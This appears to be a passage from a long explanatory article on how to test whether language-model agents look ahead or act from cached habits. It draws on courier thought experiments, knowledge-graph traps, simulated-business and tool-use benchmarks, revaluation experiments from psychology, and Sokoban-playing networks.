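The remedy is a matched pair of tasks that look the same, where the investment helps in only one. The courier's sheet can list two possible continuations, one on each bank. The entry just before stop d leads to one of them, and a spare entry that the route never reaches names the other street. Both sheets then contain the same words, so an agent that merely scans for an eastern address will find one in either version. The tester runs both versions and subtracts one purchase rate from the other.

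An agent that buys the pass on 90% of the routes that cross and 90% of those that don't buys it out of habit, and its score is zero. An agent that buys it on 85% of the routes that cross and 20% of the others scores 65 points, and its choice is sensitive to consequences. A tester who used only routes that cross would rank the first agent higher. With 100 different routes in each version, the 95% margins of error are about 8 points for the first agent and 11 for the second, so even a small experiment can tell them apart.

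A large difference rules out a fixed habit but not a conditional one. Suppose the tester replaces the sheet with two facts, the bank where the courier collects a parcel and the bank where the customer lives. If the collection point is always on the west bank, an agent can succeed by buying a pass whenever the customer lives on the east bank. Using all four combinations of banks removes this shortcut, because the pass is useful only when the banks differ, and the agent can't tell that from one address alone. An agent could still have learned to buy a pass whenever the banks differ, so a chain of entries is a stronger test.

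### How the score should change with distance

The table gives the difference in purchase rates, in percentage points, that four simple agents would produce. The figures follow from the assumptions in the first column, not from an experiment.

| Agent | Bridge at stop 5 | Stop 15 | Stop 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys, or never buys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to a hint in the wording | 65 | 65 | 65 |
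| Follows the route for exactly 10 links | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the whole route, with a 2% chance of error per link | 90 | 74 | 55 |

The agent that responds to a hint scores the same at every distance because it never follows the route. The agent that stops after 10 links can't tell the two versions apart when the bridge is more than 10 links away, so its score drops to zero. The score in the last row falls gradually, assuming that an agent that misreads an entry is equally likely to buy the pass in either version.

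A large difference that doesn't shrink with distance could mean that the agent looks ahead very accurately or that the wording contains a hint. Preventing written reasoning helps to tell which. *Think Fast* found that without it, even the best models reliably follow a chain of only five or six links, so a difference that persists at 30 links probably comes from a hint.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

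The myopic traps in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) involve questions about a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things connected by facts. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, a language model moves from the film to the director, then to the birthplace, then to the country. Most questions in one set, WebQSP, take one or two moves, while those in the other, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), typically take two to four. Each question came with a piece of the graph that contained at least one path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

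The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and varied how the agent chose its moves while keeping the scoring signal the same. Single-step choice took the move with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far and extended each one. Lookahead simulated each possible move and the best-scoring move after it, then took the first move of the pair with the highest combined score.

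To build the traps, Wang and colleagues listed every possible first move for a question. They counted a move as a trap if it had one of the highest immediate scores but led to a much worse position than another move did, because the answer was no longer reachable or the path to it was much longer. They kept only questions with at least one good first move.

The table shows their results, with CWQ first and WebQSP second in each cell. The last row is FLARE, a more elaborate search method of their own.

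| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56.3% / 51.8% | 1.6 / 1.8 | 5.2% / 6.1% |
| Beam search | 72.4% / 69.9% | 2.0 / 2.2 | 11.1% / 12.9% |
| Lookahead | 24.7% / 18.9% | 2.8 / 2.9 | 21.4% / 26.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% / 14.6% | 3.4 / 3.2 | 29.6% / 31.7% |

Looking one move past the choice more than halved the trap rate. Beam search, which keeps more paths open, raised the rate because it still ranked those paths by their immediate scores. Single-step choice was bound to do badly, though, since a trap by definition scored highly on the signal this method follows. Without a matched version in which the obvious move was right, an agent that habitually avoided such moves might also have done well.

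The position of the first error helps separate shortsighted choices from unreliable execution. An agent with a constant 5% chance of a random mistake at each step will err on the first step in only 5% of runs. A shortsighted agent will fail wherever the traps are, which here was the first move. Recovery is harder to interpret because lookahead recovered more often wherever the first error fell, but its errors may also have been less serious than those of single-step choice.

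Wang and colleagues also controlled the first move themselves. When they made every method start with a correct move, all of them performed equally well, and when they made every method start with a trap, all of them failed. They give no figures for these results. This is still the part of the experiment most worth copying, because it tests whether the first choice caused the later failure. In the courier task, the tester could give every agent a pass and see whether the gap between agents disappears. Equal performance is less surprising on a two-move question than it would be on a 40-stop route, because after a correct first move the agent has only one more move to get right.

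The trap rates don't show how often shortsightedness causes failure on ordinary questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, beam search answered between 77% and 83% of WebQSP questions correctly, depending on the agent framework. It couldn't have done so if it had entered a fatal trap on 70% of them, so either the trap rates describe a selected group of questions or many of the traps still allowed a correct answer. But when Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 failures for each method and dataset by hand, they found that early shortsighted moves were the most common cause under single-step choice and beam search.

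As questions required more moves, accuracy fell quickly under single-step choice and more slowly under lookahead. But the delay between a choice and its consequences increased along with task length, so compounding errors could explain part of the drop.

All these methods are programs wrapped around the same model, so the experiment compares scaffolds and doesn't show whether Llama looks ahead by itself. The methods could still serve as controls, because their designs determine how far ahead they look. Averaged over the two question sets and a third, GrailQA, single-step choice avoided the trap 44% of the time and lookahead 76%. If an agent under test behaved like one or the other, each trap it avoided would multiply the odds in favor of lookahead by only about 1.7, so a tester would need many such questions to reach a firm conclusion.

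Before each decision, FLARE simulates 16 futures of up to three moves each. A language model compares these futures and scores each one as a whole, and the program averages the scores of futures that begin with the same move. It takes the first move with the highest average and repeats the process from the new position, so it never commits to a complete plan. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger GPT-4o, which used single-step choice, in three of four comparisons on CWQ and WebQSP, and nearly tied in the fourth. FLARE also scores paths differently from the simpler lookahead method, so its advantage over that method may not come entirely from better search.

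### Does reasoning rule out planning?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning, and support the claim with three propositions. The first is that, for any scoring rule that prefers move a to move b, one can construct an environment in which a leads to no reward and b leads to an arbitrarily large reward one step later. An agent that follows the score picks a and gets zero.

The second example extends this to beam search. If the beam keeps eight paths, the environment offers nine worthless moves with a score of 1 and one good move with a score of 0. The worthless moves fill the beam, and the agent discards the good move before seeing its reward. In the third example, an agent in the first environment looks one step past its choice, sees the reward after b, and picks b.

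The proofs are valid, but they define reasoning as choosing the action with the highest local score. They also fix the scores first and then construct an environment in which those scores are wrong. If the scores were correct cached values, the same greedy agent would act optimally. The lookahead agent also has the advantage of an accurate simulator. With a bad enough simulator, it would choose wrongly too.

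A reasoning model can write out where each move leads before it chooses, so its preference can change with the environment. The propositions don't establish whether it will. One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that training can make up for the lack of an explicit search program. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting. Wang and colleagues credit the trained policy with partial lookahead. It may equally have learned good cached values, and the success rate can't distinguish the two.

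*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) more directly supports the view that reasoning models are shortsighted. It reports that their written reasoning looks like a search through possible moves, but that deeper search does not guide the moves they choose. This finding is about particular models, and one trained differently could behave otherwise.

The propositions do help in designing a distance test. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues analyze an agent that looks k steps ahead in an environment where every reward lies just beyond that limit. All its options look equal, so it falls back on the local score, which favors the wrong one. Over a task of H steps, it misses at least (H − 1)/(k + 1) rewards, rounded down. With H = 41 and k = 3, it misses at least ten. This failure just beyond the lookahead limit is the sudden drop that the courier table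 shows just past the tenth link.

Testers can count the planning depth k in two ways. In the third proposition, an agent with k = 1 sees the reward one step after its choice. In the appendix, an agent with k = 1 sees only the immediate reward, so it would fail in the environment where the first agent succeeds. Testers who publish a planning depth should specify whether it counts the choice itself.

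### A matched pair in a simulated business

The courier can work out at the depot whether the pass will be worthwhile, but in real work an agent often has to discover delayed effects as it goes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tests this with SMB Bench, a simulation in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Six restaurants and caterers place regular orders. When the agent has too little stock to fill them, it can pay for emergency cover, which buys the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

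In a normal quarter, a short delivery costs some compensation and the lost sale. In a customer-loss quarter, customers who receive short deliveries also order less in the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce a customer's volume by two-thirds. Investing early in emergency cover therefore has a much larger delayed benefit in a customer-loss quarter than in a normal one. Everything the agent could see on the first day was byte-for-byte identical in both versions. Bansal and colleagues also screened out tasks in which a blind habit, generous default settings or chance could be mistaken for adaptation.

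Because the first day looks the same, an agent has no reason to choose differently on that day. A difference can appear only after orders begin to fall, and the agent must then notice the drop, connect it to its short deliveries and change its behavior. SMB Bench therefore tests a longer chain of abilities than the courier task, so an agent that fails may still be able to look ahead once it knows how the customers behave.

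Bansal and colleagues measured the share of the customers' business that each agent had protected with emergency cover. Their adaptation score is the rise in that share between day 14 and day 88 of customer-loss quarters, minus the same rise in normal quarters. Claude Fable 5.1 scored −12.4 because its cover rose by 13.2 points in customer-loss quarters and 25.6 points in normal ones. Without the subtraction, the 13.2-point rise would have looked like learning.

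None of the 15 models for which they calculated this difference had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. The largest estimate was 20.2 points, for Claude Fable 5.2, with an interval from −3.8 to 44.2. With only about 18 runs in each version, the intervals are so wide that some models could still have adapted substantially. The measure can also miss early learning. GPT-6 Astra already had 93.5% cover by day 14 in customer-loss quarters and 77.5% in normal ones, and it may have begun responding to its customers before the measurement started. Gemini 4 Carbon had full cover at both points in both versions. This resembles the 90%-against-90% habit, although an agent that foresaw the risk on the first day might also protect everyone.

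Profit would have been a poor measure of planning, because a fixed routine could earn more than the models' own decisions. A buying rule that never changed and took no notes made $6,412 a quarter, and only three of 16 models averaged more. A scripted expert that protected all customers from the first day made $10,795, more than any of the models.

Models often identified a problem without promptly acting on it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which customers could cut their orders. In 69 of them, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall, but it then protected all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of those quarters. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 runs and never acted on it that quickly.

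A tester also has to check that the missed action would have helped. SMB Bench can restart a run from any morning with the same later events, so Bansal and colleagues replayed periods after serious shortages when GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it should buy more stock. In the original runs, Astra had raised its orders in 3 of 26 cases and Sol in 5 of 24. When the replay placed the orders the models had described, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. Like the forced first move in the graph experiment, the replay shows that the choice itself affected the result.

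Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and tested it on an unseen business. The test prompt included advice to protect all customers from the first morning, and the trained model did so in all 12 quarters. Unlike the untrained model, it never withdrew that protection in normal or customer-loss quarters. Its estimated profit was $1,489 a quarter higher, with a standard error of $1,133, so the financial benefit is uncertain. Even a clear gain wouldn't have shown better planning, because the model followed the same rule whether or not customers reacted to shortages.

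These results come from a company's preprint about one kind of simulated business, and its creators chose delayed effects large enough to matter.

### Other reasons for the same choice

An agent may fail to act on a delayed consequence because it has forgotten about the consequence. SMB Bench starts a new conversation each morning, so the agent remembers only what it has written in its notes. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save more text than the system allowed at once. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 consecutive days without saving a note, and in those runs it scored far below its average. To rule out forgetting, a tester can keep all the relevant information in view when the agent makes its choice, then ask it to repeat the key facts.

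Doubt about the payoff can look like limited lookahead. Suppose the courier can follow the entire route but thinks each stop carries a 2% chance that the company will cancel the rest of the shift. The pass is worth buying only if the courier is more than 50% likely to reach the bridge. If the bridge is at stop d, that likelihood is 0.98^d, which first falls below 50% at stop 35. The courier will therefore buy the pass when the bridge is at stop 34 but not at stop 35, as if it could see exactly 34 stops ahead. Training that discounts later rewards can have the same effect. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* raises the similar possibility that models rely on shallow search because they have learned to treat distant futures as unreliable.

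Raising the toll helps separate these explanations. If the toll rises from 10 to 20, the pass is worth buying when the chance of reaching the bridge is above 25%, so the courier that doubts it will get that far should buy the pass for a bridge anywhere on the 40-stop route. An agent that can't plan past stop 34 will still miss a bridge at stop 35, however high the toll. The tester can also promise that the shift will run to the end, or give the agent practice rounds in which late payoffs always arrive.

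The wording of the task can matter more than the payoffs. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children chose between one treat now and a larger reward later. The model could claim 1 point at any minute or wait about 20 simulated minutes for 2 points. Over 19,200 runs, it claimed the early reward 24% of the time. The odds of claiming it in any given minute were about 66 times higher when the prompt cast the model as a child than as an adult. When the prompt assigned it no age or appetite for sweets, it almost always waited.

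Waiting was worth the same in all these conditions, so a different calculation of the payoffs can't explain the changes in behavior. The model may have been acting out what a child would do. Written explanations can also follow the role. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran a similar task with eight mostly older or small models, which took the early reward in about one run in six. Models playing children mainly cited impulse or craving, while those playing seniors mainly cited costs and benefits. A tester who read only the explanations from models playing seniors might mistake them for evidence of planning.

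Even the runs without a role don't show that a model compared the two futures, because it may be following the well-known moral of the marshmallow experiment, that waiting is wise. A tester could write a matched version that keeps the story but adds a small charge for each minute of waiting, so that the total charge exceeds the value of the second treat. An agent that follows the familiar moral will wait in both versions. The tester can also move the task to an unfamiliar setting, give the options neutral names and change their order.

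## Changing goals and routes partway through a task

A tester can tell whether an agent is looking ahead or relying on cached values by changing a reward or route after the agent has learned the task. Cached values lag behind the change, while lookahead can account for it right away. Psychologists devised such revaluation tests to find out when animals act out of habit.

In the classic version, outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter removes the lever and puts the rat off the food, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. When the experimenter returns the lever, pressing it delivers no food, so the rat can't learn from pressing that a press is now worth less. The rat will press less if it connects the lever with a food it no longer wants, but as eagerly as before if it has only a stored value for pressing.

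### Payoffs that keep changing

Devaluation changes an outcome's value once. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduces a two-step task in which values change continually, so one person makes about 200 informative choices. In each round, the person picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. The screen offers two more symbols, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying money.

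Suppose someone picks A, lands on blue even though A usually leads elsewhere, and wins. A learner that repeats whatever earned a reward becomes more likely to pick A again, while one that looks ahead becomes more likely to pick B, because blue now seems worth reaching and B usually leads there. The 17 people in the experiment did some of both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to their choices, the median weights were 61% on cached values and 39% on lookahead.

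A low score for lookahead on this task doesn't show that someone can't plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version gave people little incentive to look ahead, and that a later version rewarded it more. Anyone adapting the task for an AI agent should first check by simulation that an agent that plans would earn clearly more reward than one that acts from habit. The design also doesn't rule out a shortcut for language models. With enough practice, a model that can see the previous round in its context could learn to switch symbols after an unlikely screen and a win, without working out where either symbol leads.

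### Changing a reward or changing a route

Both of these tests change only rewards. A third kind of learner, which neither looks ahead nor stores finished values, can handle that. Six rooms are enough to show how, in a layout from Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*:

```
lobby → room 1 → room 3 → room 5 ($10)
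lobby → room 2 → room 4 → room 6 ($50)
```

After exploring both sides, any competent learner chooses room 2. The tester then makes one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the tester places the learner in room 3, and it walks to room 5 and finds $100. In transition revaluation, the money stays where it was, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. In both cases, the learner sees the change without passing through the lobby, and room 1 is the right choice when it returns there.

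A learner with cached values updates its values for the rooms it has just visited. It has not started from the lobby again, so its values there stay at $10 and $50. A planner stores where each room leads and what it contains, and retraces both paths when it has to choose.

The third learner uses a successor representation. For each choice, it stores how often it expects to visit every later room, and it stores the reward in each room separately. It then computes

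value of a choice = sum over rooms of (expected visits × reward in that room)

with distant visits counting for less if the learner discounts the future. When room 5 gains $100, the sum for room 1 rises at once. When the doors change, the learner still expects room 1 to lead to room 5, because it stored that prediction before the change. The table shows the values each learner assigns to rooms 1 and 2, without discounting.

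| Learner | Before the change | After the reward change | After the route change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 (wrong) | $10 / $50 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | $10 / $50 | $100 / $50 (right) | $10 / $50 (wrong) |
| Planner | $10 / $50 | $100 / $50 (right) | $50 / $10 (right) |

Researchers traditionally took success after either change as a sign of model-based learning, according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. The table shows why success after a changed reward is weak evidence of model-based learning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that ordinary model-free learning can produce such flexible choices if it uses stored predictions of this kind.

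People seem to use a mixture of strategies. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, 2017) taught 58 people sequences of three images that ended in rewards. The researchers then changed the rewards or the links between images, showing people only the later part of each sequence, and asked which opening image they now preferred. People adjusted to both changes, but they adjusted more to new rewards and took longer to answer after new links. People relying only on cached values would not have adjusted at all, while planning alone would have led them to adjust equally to both changes.

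A simulation in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* illustrates that a planner would show the same gap if it learned new routes more slowly than new rewards. Another condition, policy revaluation, helps distinguish such a planner from a successor representation. Suppose room 3 has a second door, to an empty room 7 that the learner had no reason to visit. The tester then puts $100 in room 7. Only a reward has changed, so the planner has no new route to learn. The successor representation still fails, because its predictions for room 1 follow the learner's old habit of going on to room 5.

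It is harder to tell when an agent plans. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes how people can do part of the evaluation before they face a choice, by replaying memories. An agent that updates its notes after hearing of a change could also do some of its evaluation early, and would then pass the test without looking ahead in the lobby.

Agents built to plan can also fail. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Dreamer V2, MuZero and PlaNet, three systems that plan with a learned model of their environment, didn't adapt properly to changed rewards. A planner whose model is out of date will plan for the environment as it was before the change. A tester should therefore ask the agent what each room now contains and where it leads before treating a wrong choice as a failure to look ahead.

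### From practice to prompts

CogEval adapted these tests for language models in 2023. Its prompts described rooms, social ties or related objects, then a change, and the model had to make the best choice. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, averaged 0.67 out of 1 after a reward change, 0.60 after a route change and 0.21 after a policy change. These scores mostly show that GPT-4 had trouble with the layouts themselves, because it scored only 0.58 on choosing the best path before anything had changed. The low score for policy changes fits a successor representation but is weak evidence for one, since an agent with outdated habits should do well before a change and badly after it. The shape of the layout also strongly affected scores, which makes averages for different conditions hard to compare.

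The failures on larger layouts are more informative. In a layout with dense clusters of rooms, GPT-4 could list which rooms were directly connected but couldn't reliably chain those connections into a route. In 30 attempts at the lowest randomness setting, it never found the shortest path to a room one cluster away. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that language models had no planning ability of their own, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

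In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how models store such links. They gave 11 open models pairs of statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relationships that the statements only implied. They swapped parts of the models' activations between prompts and found that models mostly stored the two links separately and combined them when a question required it. If a model stores doors between rooms in the same way, changing a door should alter every answer that depends on it, as it would for a planner. However, combining two links to answer a question does not amount to comparing two courses of action.

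Training matters too. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids. One model learned to produce shortest paths after reading a walk that visited every square once. It solved all the test grids of that kind, but only 3.6% of edge-to-edge paths on a five-by-five grid, and none when the walk had a different length. Another model, trained to predict random walks, developed a map-like representation and predicted valid next steps on five-by-five grids 98.3% of the time. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the models had different tasks, but the first model's perfect score came from a method that broke down when the layout changed.

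Revaluation tests work differently when a prompt describes the whole environment. In the experiments on people, participants learn the old values through practice, and the change makes those values wrong. A language model that reads about the rooms and the change in one prompt has not practiced in that building, so it has no old habit to overcome. Momennejad and colleagues point out that their shorter prompts also spell out every path from start to finish, so the model has only one step to edit.

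The six-room prompts also allow a simpler shortcut. Both changes make room 1 the right answer, so a model that switches whenever something changes will pass both. The tester can add a version that raises the amount in room 5 to only $40, so that room 2 remains the better choice. The tester can also list the doors separately and in random order, like the entries on the courier's route sheet, so that the prompt doesn't give the model ready-made paths.

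To restore the conflict between habit and lookahead, a tester can train an open model on many runs through one building until it heads for room 2 without being given the layout. The tester then tells it in one sentence that the doors of rooms 3 and 4 have changed, without mentioning the lobby. If training is impractical, the tester can use a habit the model already has, such as building a compatibility layer before a migration, and add a fact that makes the habit wasteful. Running the same task without that fact shows how strong the habit was.

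### Announcing an obstacle early

For an agent that acts over many steps, the tester can announce an obstacle long before the agent reaches it and check whether the steps in between change. Suppose the courier is walking along a main street with numbered corners, towards a customer at corner 12. At corner 3, the courier gets a message that the street is closed at corner 9. The only detour is a side street that starts at corner 4 and reaches the customer in 10 steps, two more than the main street would have taken from there.

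A planner takes the side street at corner 4 and arrives 10 steps later. A reactive agent stays on the main street because that route is shorter, walks five steps to the closure and five steps back, and then takes the side street, arriving 20 steps after first reaching corner 4.

Agents can also fall between these two. One that looks three steps ahead will notice the problem at corner 6, turn back there and waste four steps. In general, an agent that looks k steps ahead, with k below 5, wastes 2 × (5 − k) steps. The tester can therefore estimate an agent's planning depth from where it turns back, and can check the estimate by moving the closure to corner 10, which should move the turning point to corner 7. If the agent turned back at corner 6 only because it happened to reread its messages there, its turning point would not move with the closure.

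The courier could still be turning off at corner 4 out of a habit of taking the next exit after any warning. Two variations reveal such a habit. In one, a second side street leaves at corner 7 and reaches the customer in 6 steps, so the route through corner 7 takes 9 steps in total and is shorter than turning off at corner 4. In the other, the closure is on a street the courier won't use.

| Agent | Only exit at corner 4 | Better exit at corner 7 | Closure on another street |
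|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the routes | Turns at 4 | Turns at 7 | Stays on the main street |
| Takes the next exit after any warning | Turns at 4 | Turns at 4 | Turns at 4 |
| Reacts only at the closure | Goes to 9, returns to 4 | Goes to 9, returns to 7 | Stays on the main street |

The message should report the closure without suggesting what to do about it. If the agent misses the turn, the tester should ask it what the message said, in case it forgot. If the agent writes out a comparison of the two routes before turning, it probably looked ahead in its written reasoning, but only changing or removing parts of that reasoning can show whether the reasoning determined which route it took.

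An obstacle that the agent meets without warning instead tests how well it recovers. The planner and the reactive agent both walk to corner 9, since neither has any reason to turn off earlier. An agent can then recover well by going back to the nearest exit it hasn't tried. CogEval's detour prompts require even less, because they return the model to the lobby after reporting the blocked door.

The unannounced version is still useful as a baseline. If an agent takes 20 steps from corner 4 without the warning and 10 with it, the warning saved all ten wasted steps. If it takes 20 both times, it did not use the warning. Comparing an agent with itself also removes most of the effect of clumsy execution, which should add about the same number of steps in both versions.

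### Dropping a subgoal that has become pointless

The reverse test makes part of a plan unnecessary. Suppose the courier's plan includes a four-step round trip to a shop for a key, because the customer's gate is locked. Before reaching the shop, the courier learns that the gate will be open all day. A planner works out that it no longer needs the key and skips the shop. An agent that is just working through its list fetches the key anyway.

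No obstacle appears in this version. The agent that fetches the key finishes the task and receives no error message, so good error recovery can't be mistaken for foresight. Scorers have to count unnecessary steps, because checking only whether the parcel arrived would miss the difference.

In a matched control, the same key also opens the box where the customer wants the parcel left. The courier gets the same message about the gate but still needs the key. An agent that drops a subgoal whenever it hears that something has become easier will fail this control.

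An agent that plans ahead may still fetch an unnecessary key because it doubts that the gate will stay open or treats every item on the list as an order. The instructions should therefore say that the courier may skip any errand that doesn't help with the delivery, and the message about the gate should come from a source the agent has reason to trust.

### Blocked tools in PlanBench-XL

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of changed routes. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 software tools, each of which turns some pieces of information into others, such as an order number into a refund status. The agent has to search for tools, find a chain of at least five calls that leads to the answer, and finish within 100 turns. In the blocked version, the environment replaces some useful tools with faulty or unsuitable ones but always leaves at least one working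 path.

GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the tasks correctly when nothing was blocked. Its accuracy fell to about 30% when blocking left a single path, and to 11.36% under the most severe blocking, which left only the longest path. The agent gets no advance notice of the blocks, just as the courier discovers the street closure only on arrival, so even an agent with excellent foresight would run into the same faulty tools. The lower scores therefore don't by themselves show that the agent can't replan.

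Some of the drop comes from failures the agents didn't notice. A faulty tool might return an error message, or it might silently return a wrong value, such as "tuna" for a refund status. When only one path was left, silent failures lowered every model's accuracy more than error messages or misleadingly similar tools did. After a silent failure, GPT-5.4 used the wrong value in a later call 55.9% of the time. No agent used an error message in a later call. Wrong values in the history may then cause further mistakes, much as planted errors did in the running-total experiments.

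Unnoticed failures can't easily explain why the longest path was so much harder than the average one, since both settings contain faulty tools. But longer paths also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each call carried the same risk of a fatal error, a path 1.8 times as long would lower accuracy from 30% to 11%, even with no difference in planning. Researchers therefore need to compare the drop with the added length before attributing it to poor replanning.

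The unblocked runs give better evidence that agents have trouble choosing a path. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures in these runs, the agent made some progress, then called a tool that led nowhere useful and never recovered. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the agent had found a useful tool before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, so it was choosing badly among tools it knew about. Poor lookahead could produce this pattern, but so could a preference for recently found tools, which the agent used in 74.1% of the unhelpful calls.

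Some agents also gave up. In 80.6% of its failures on blocked tasks, GPT-5.4 said it couldn't determine the answer, even though it had been told that every task had a solution. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points when pushed to continue after a wrong answer.

The agents could search forward, for tools that accept the information they already had, or backward, for tools that produce the information they wanted. Models that searched backward more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.80 across models. This might be a sign of planning, but stronger models may also search backward more often and score higher for other reasons.

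Three more conditions would show how much each weakness contributes. If the tester names the faulty tools at the start, any improvement comes from the agent no longer having to detect them. If the tester also supplies the remaining path, the agent doesn't have to find it, and any failures that persist are failures of execution. To test foresight, the tester could announce at the third call that a tool needed at the ninth will stop working, and see whether the agent changes its fourth call.

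### What success across many goals implies

The tests so far change one goal or one route at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds across a very large set of goals contains a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability that taking a given action in one state leads to a given next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, which the agent can observe completely. From any state, some series of actions can reach any other. The tester gives the agent goals made of up to n subgoals in order, including either-or goals that it can satisfy in more than one way. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate each P with an error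 of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and at most about 0.05 when n = 201.

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to estimate a probability. Suppose a drawbridge is down with probability P whenever the courier tries to cross, and the courier will try 100 times. With its first action, the courier chooses whether its goal is to find the bridge down at most 60 times or more than 60 times. A capable agent picks the more likely goal. As the tester raises the threshold from 0 to 100, the agent's choice switches near 100 × P, so the tester can estimate P from the threshold where the switch occurs.

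Longer goals are essential because, as Richens and colleagues also prove, an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. In small simulated environments with 20 states, their method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

Richens and colleagues show that the choices of an agent with such broad success contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. In this sense the agent contains a world model, whether or not it uses that information to compare future courses of action. The researchers explicitly don't claim that such an agent must be planning. An agent could satisfy the theorem without looking ahead, by using a vast table that lists a good action for every history and goal, or separate cached values for every goal.

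Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result on agents that adapt to new environments. They argue that adapting to a new environment, such as one where routes have changed, requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. To find out whether an agent uses its world model, a tester could announce that one link has changed and then give the agent many goals, only some of which depend on that link. An agent that plans should change its choices only for the goals that depend on the link. An agent that looks up answers in a table compiled before the change would keep giving the old answers, unless the table also had entries for the announcement.

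## Giving extra thinking time and checking whether written lookahead is used

The thinking-time test gives an agent more computation before it acts, but no new information, and checks whether it does better. The extra computation should help an agent that works out consequences when it faces a choice, but not one that relies on cached values, since waiting doesn't change those values.

The tester has to set the extra thinking time, because an agent that decides for itself how long to think will usually spend longest on the hardest choices, which are also the ones it most often gets wrong. Longer thinking can then be associated with worse choices even if it helps. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports this association in chess, where the longer players spent on a move, the less likely they were to choose the one a chess engine rated best.

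### Three signs of planning in Sokoban

Researchers have checked this test against what happens inside a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the opening section. The player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner is stuck, and a box against a long straight wall can only slide along that wall, so the level is lost if no target lies there. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake, because the box may block the only corridor to the other targets. Since the game gives a point for each box on a target, such a push is a myopic trap.

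The best recurrent network from Guez and colleagues, DRC, showed all three of their behavioral signs of planning: it generalized, learned from little data and benefited from extra time to think. Before each move, it passes the picture of the board through its three layers three times. It keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue working on the same problem.

DRC trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. A smaller version, with one layer and one pass per move, lost 18.5%. When the researchers cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000, DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5 points for the smaller version. To test whether extra thinking time helped, they kept the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. DRC then solved about 5% more levels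 of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network, which did not preserve the layout of the board in its memory, did not improve.

Well-generalized cached values could explain the results with seven boxes and with few training levels, but they less easily explain the gain from extra time. DRC's architecture offers another possible explanation for that gain. Each filter covers a small patch of the board, so information may need several passes to travel from one side to the other. The extra steps might only have let the network combine information from the whole board before it applied a learned rule.

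### What the network does with the extra time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, while more than 16 led to a slight decline. The shortest solution tended to be longer on levels that needed more thinking time.

The gains were also larger where the obvious first moves were wrong. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps. This would be expected if the extra time let the network avoid moves that look good only in the short term. A network that only needed longer to read the board would be less likely to improve most on such levels.

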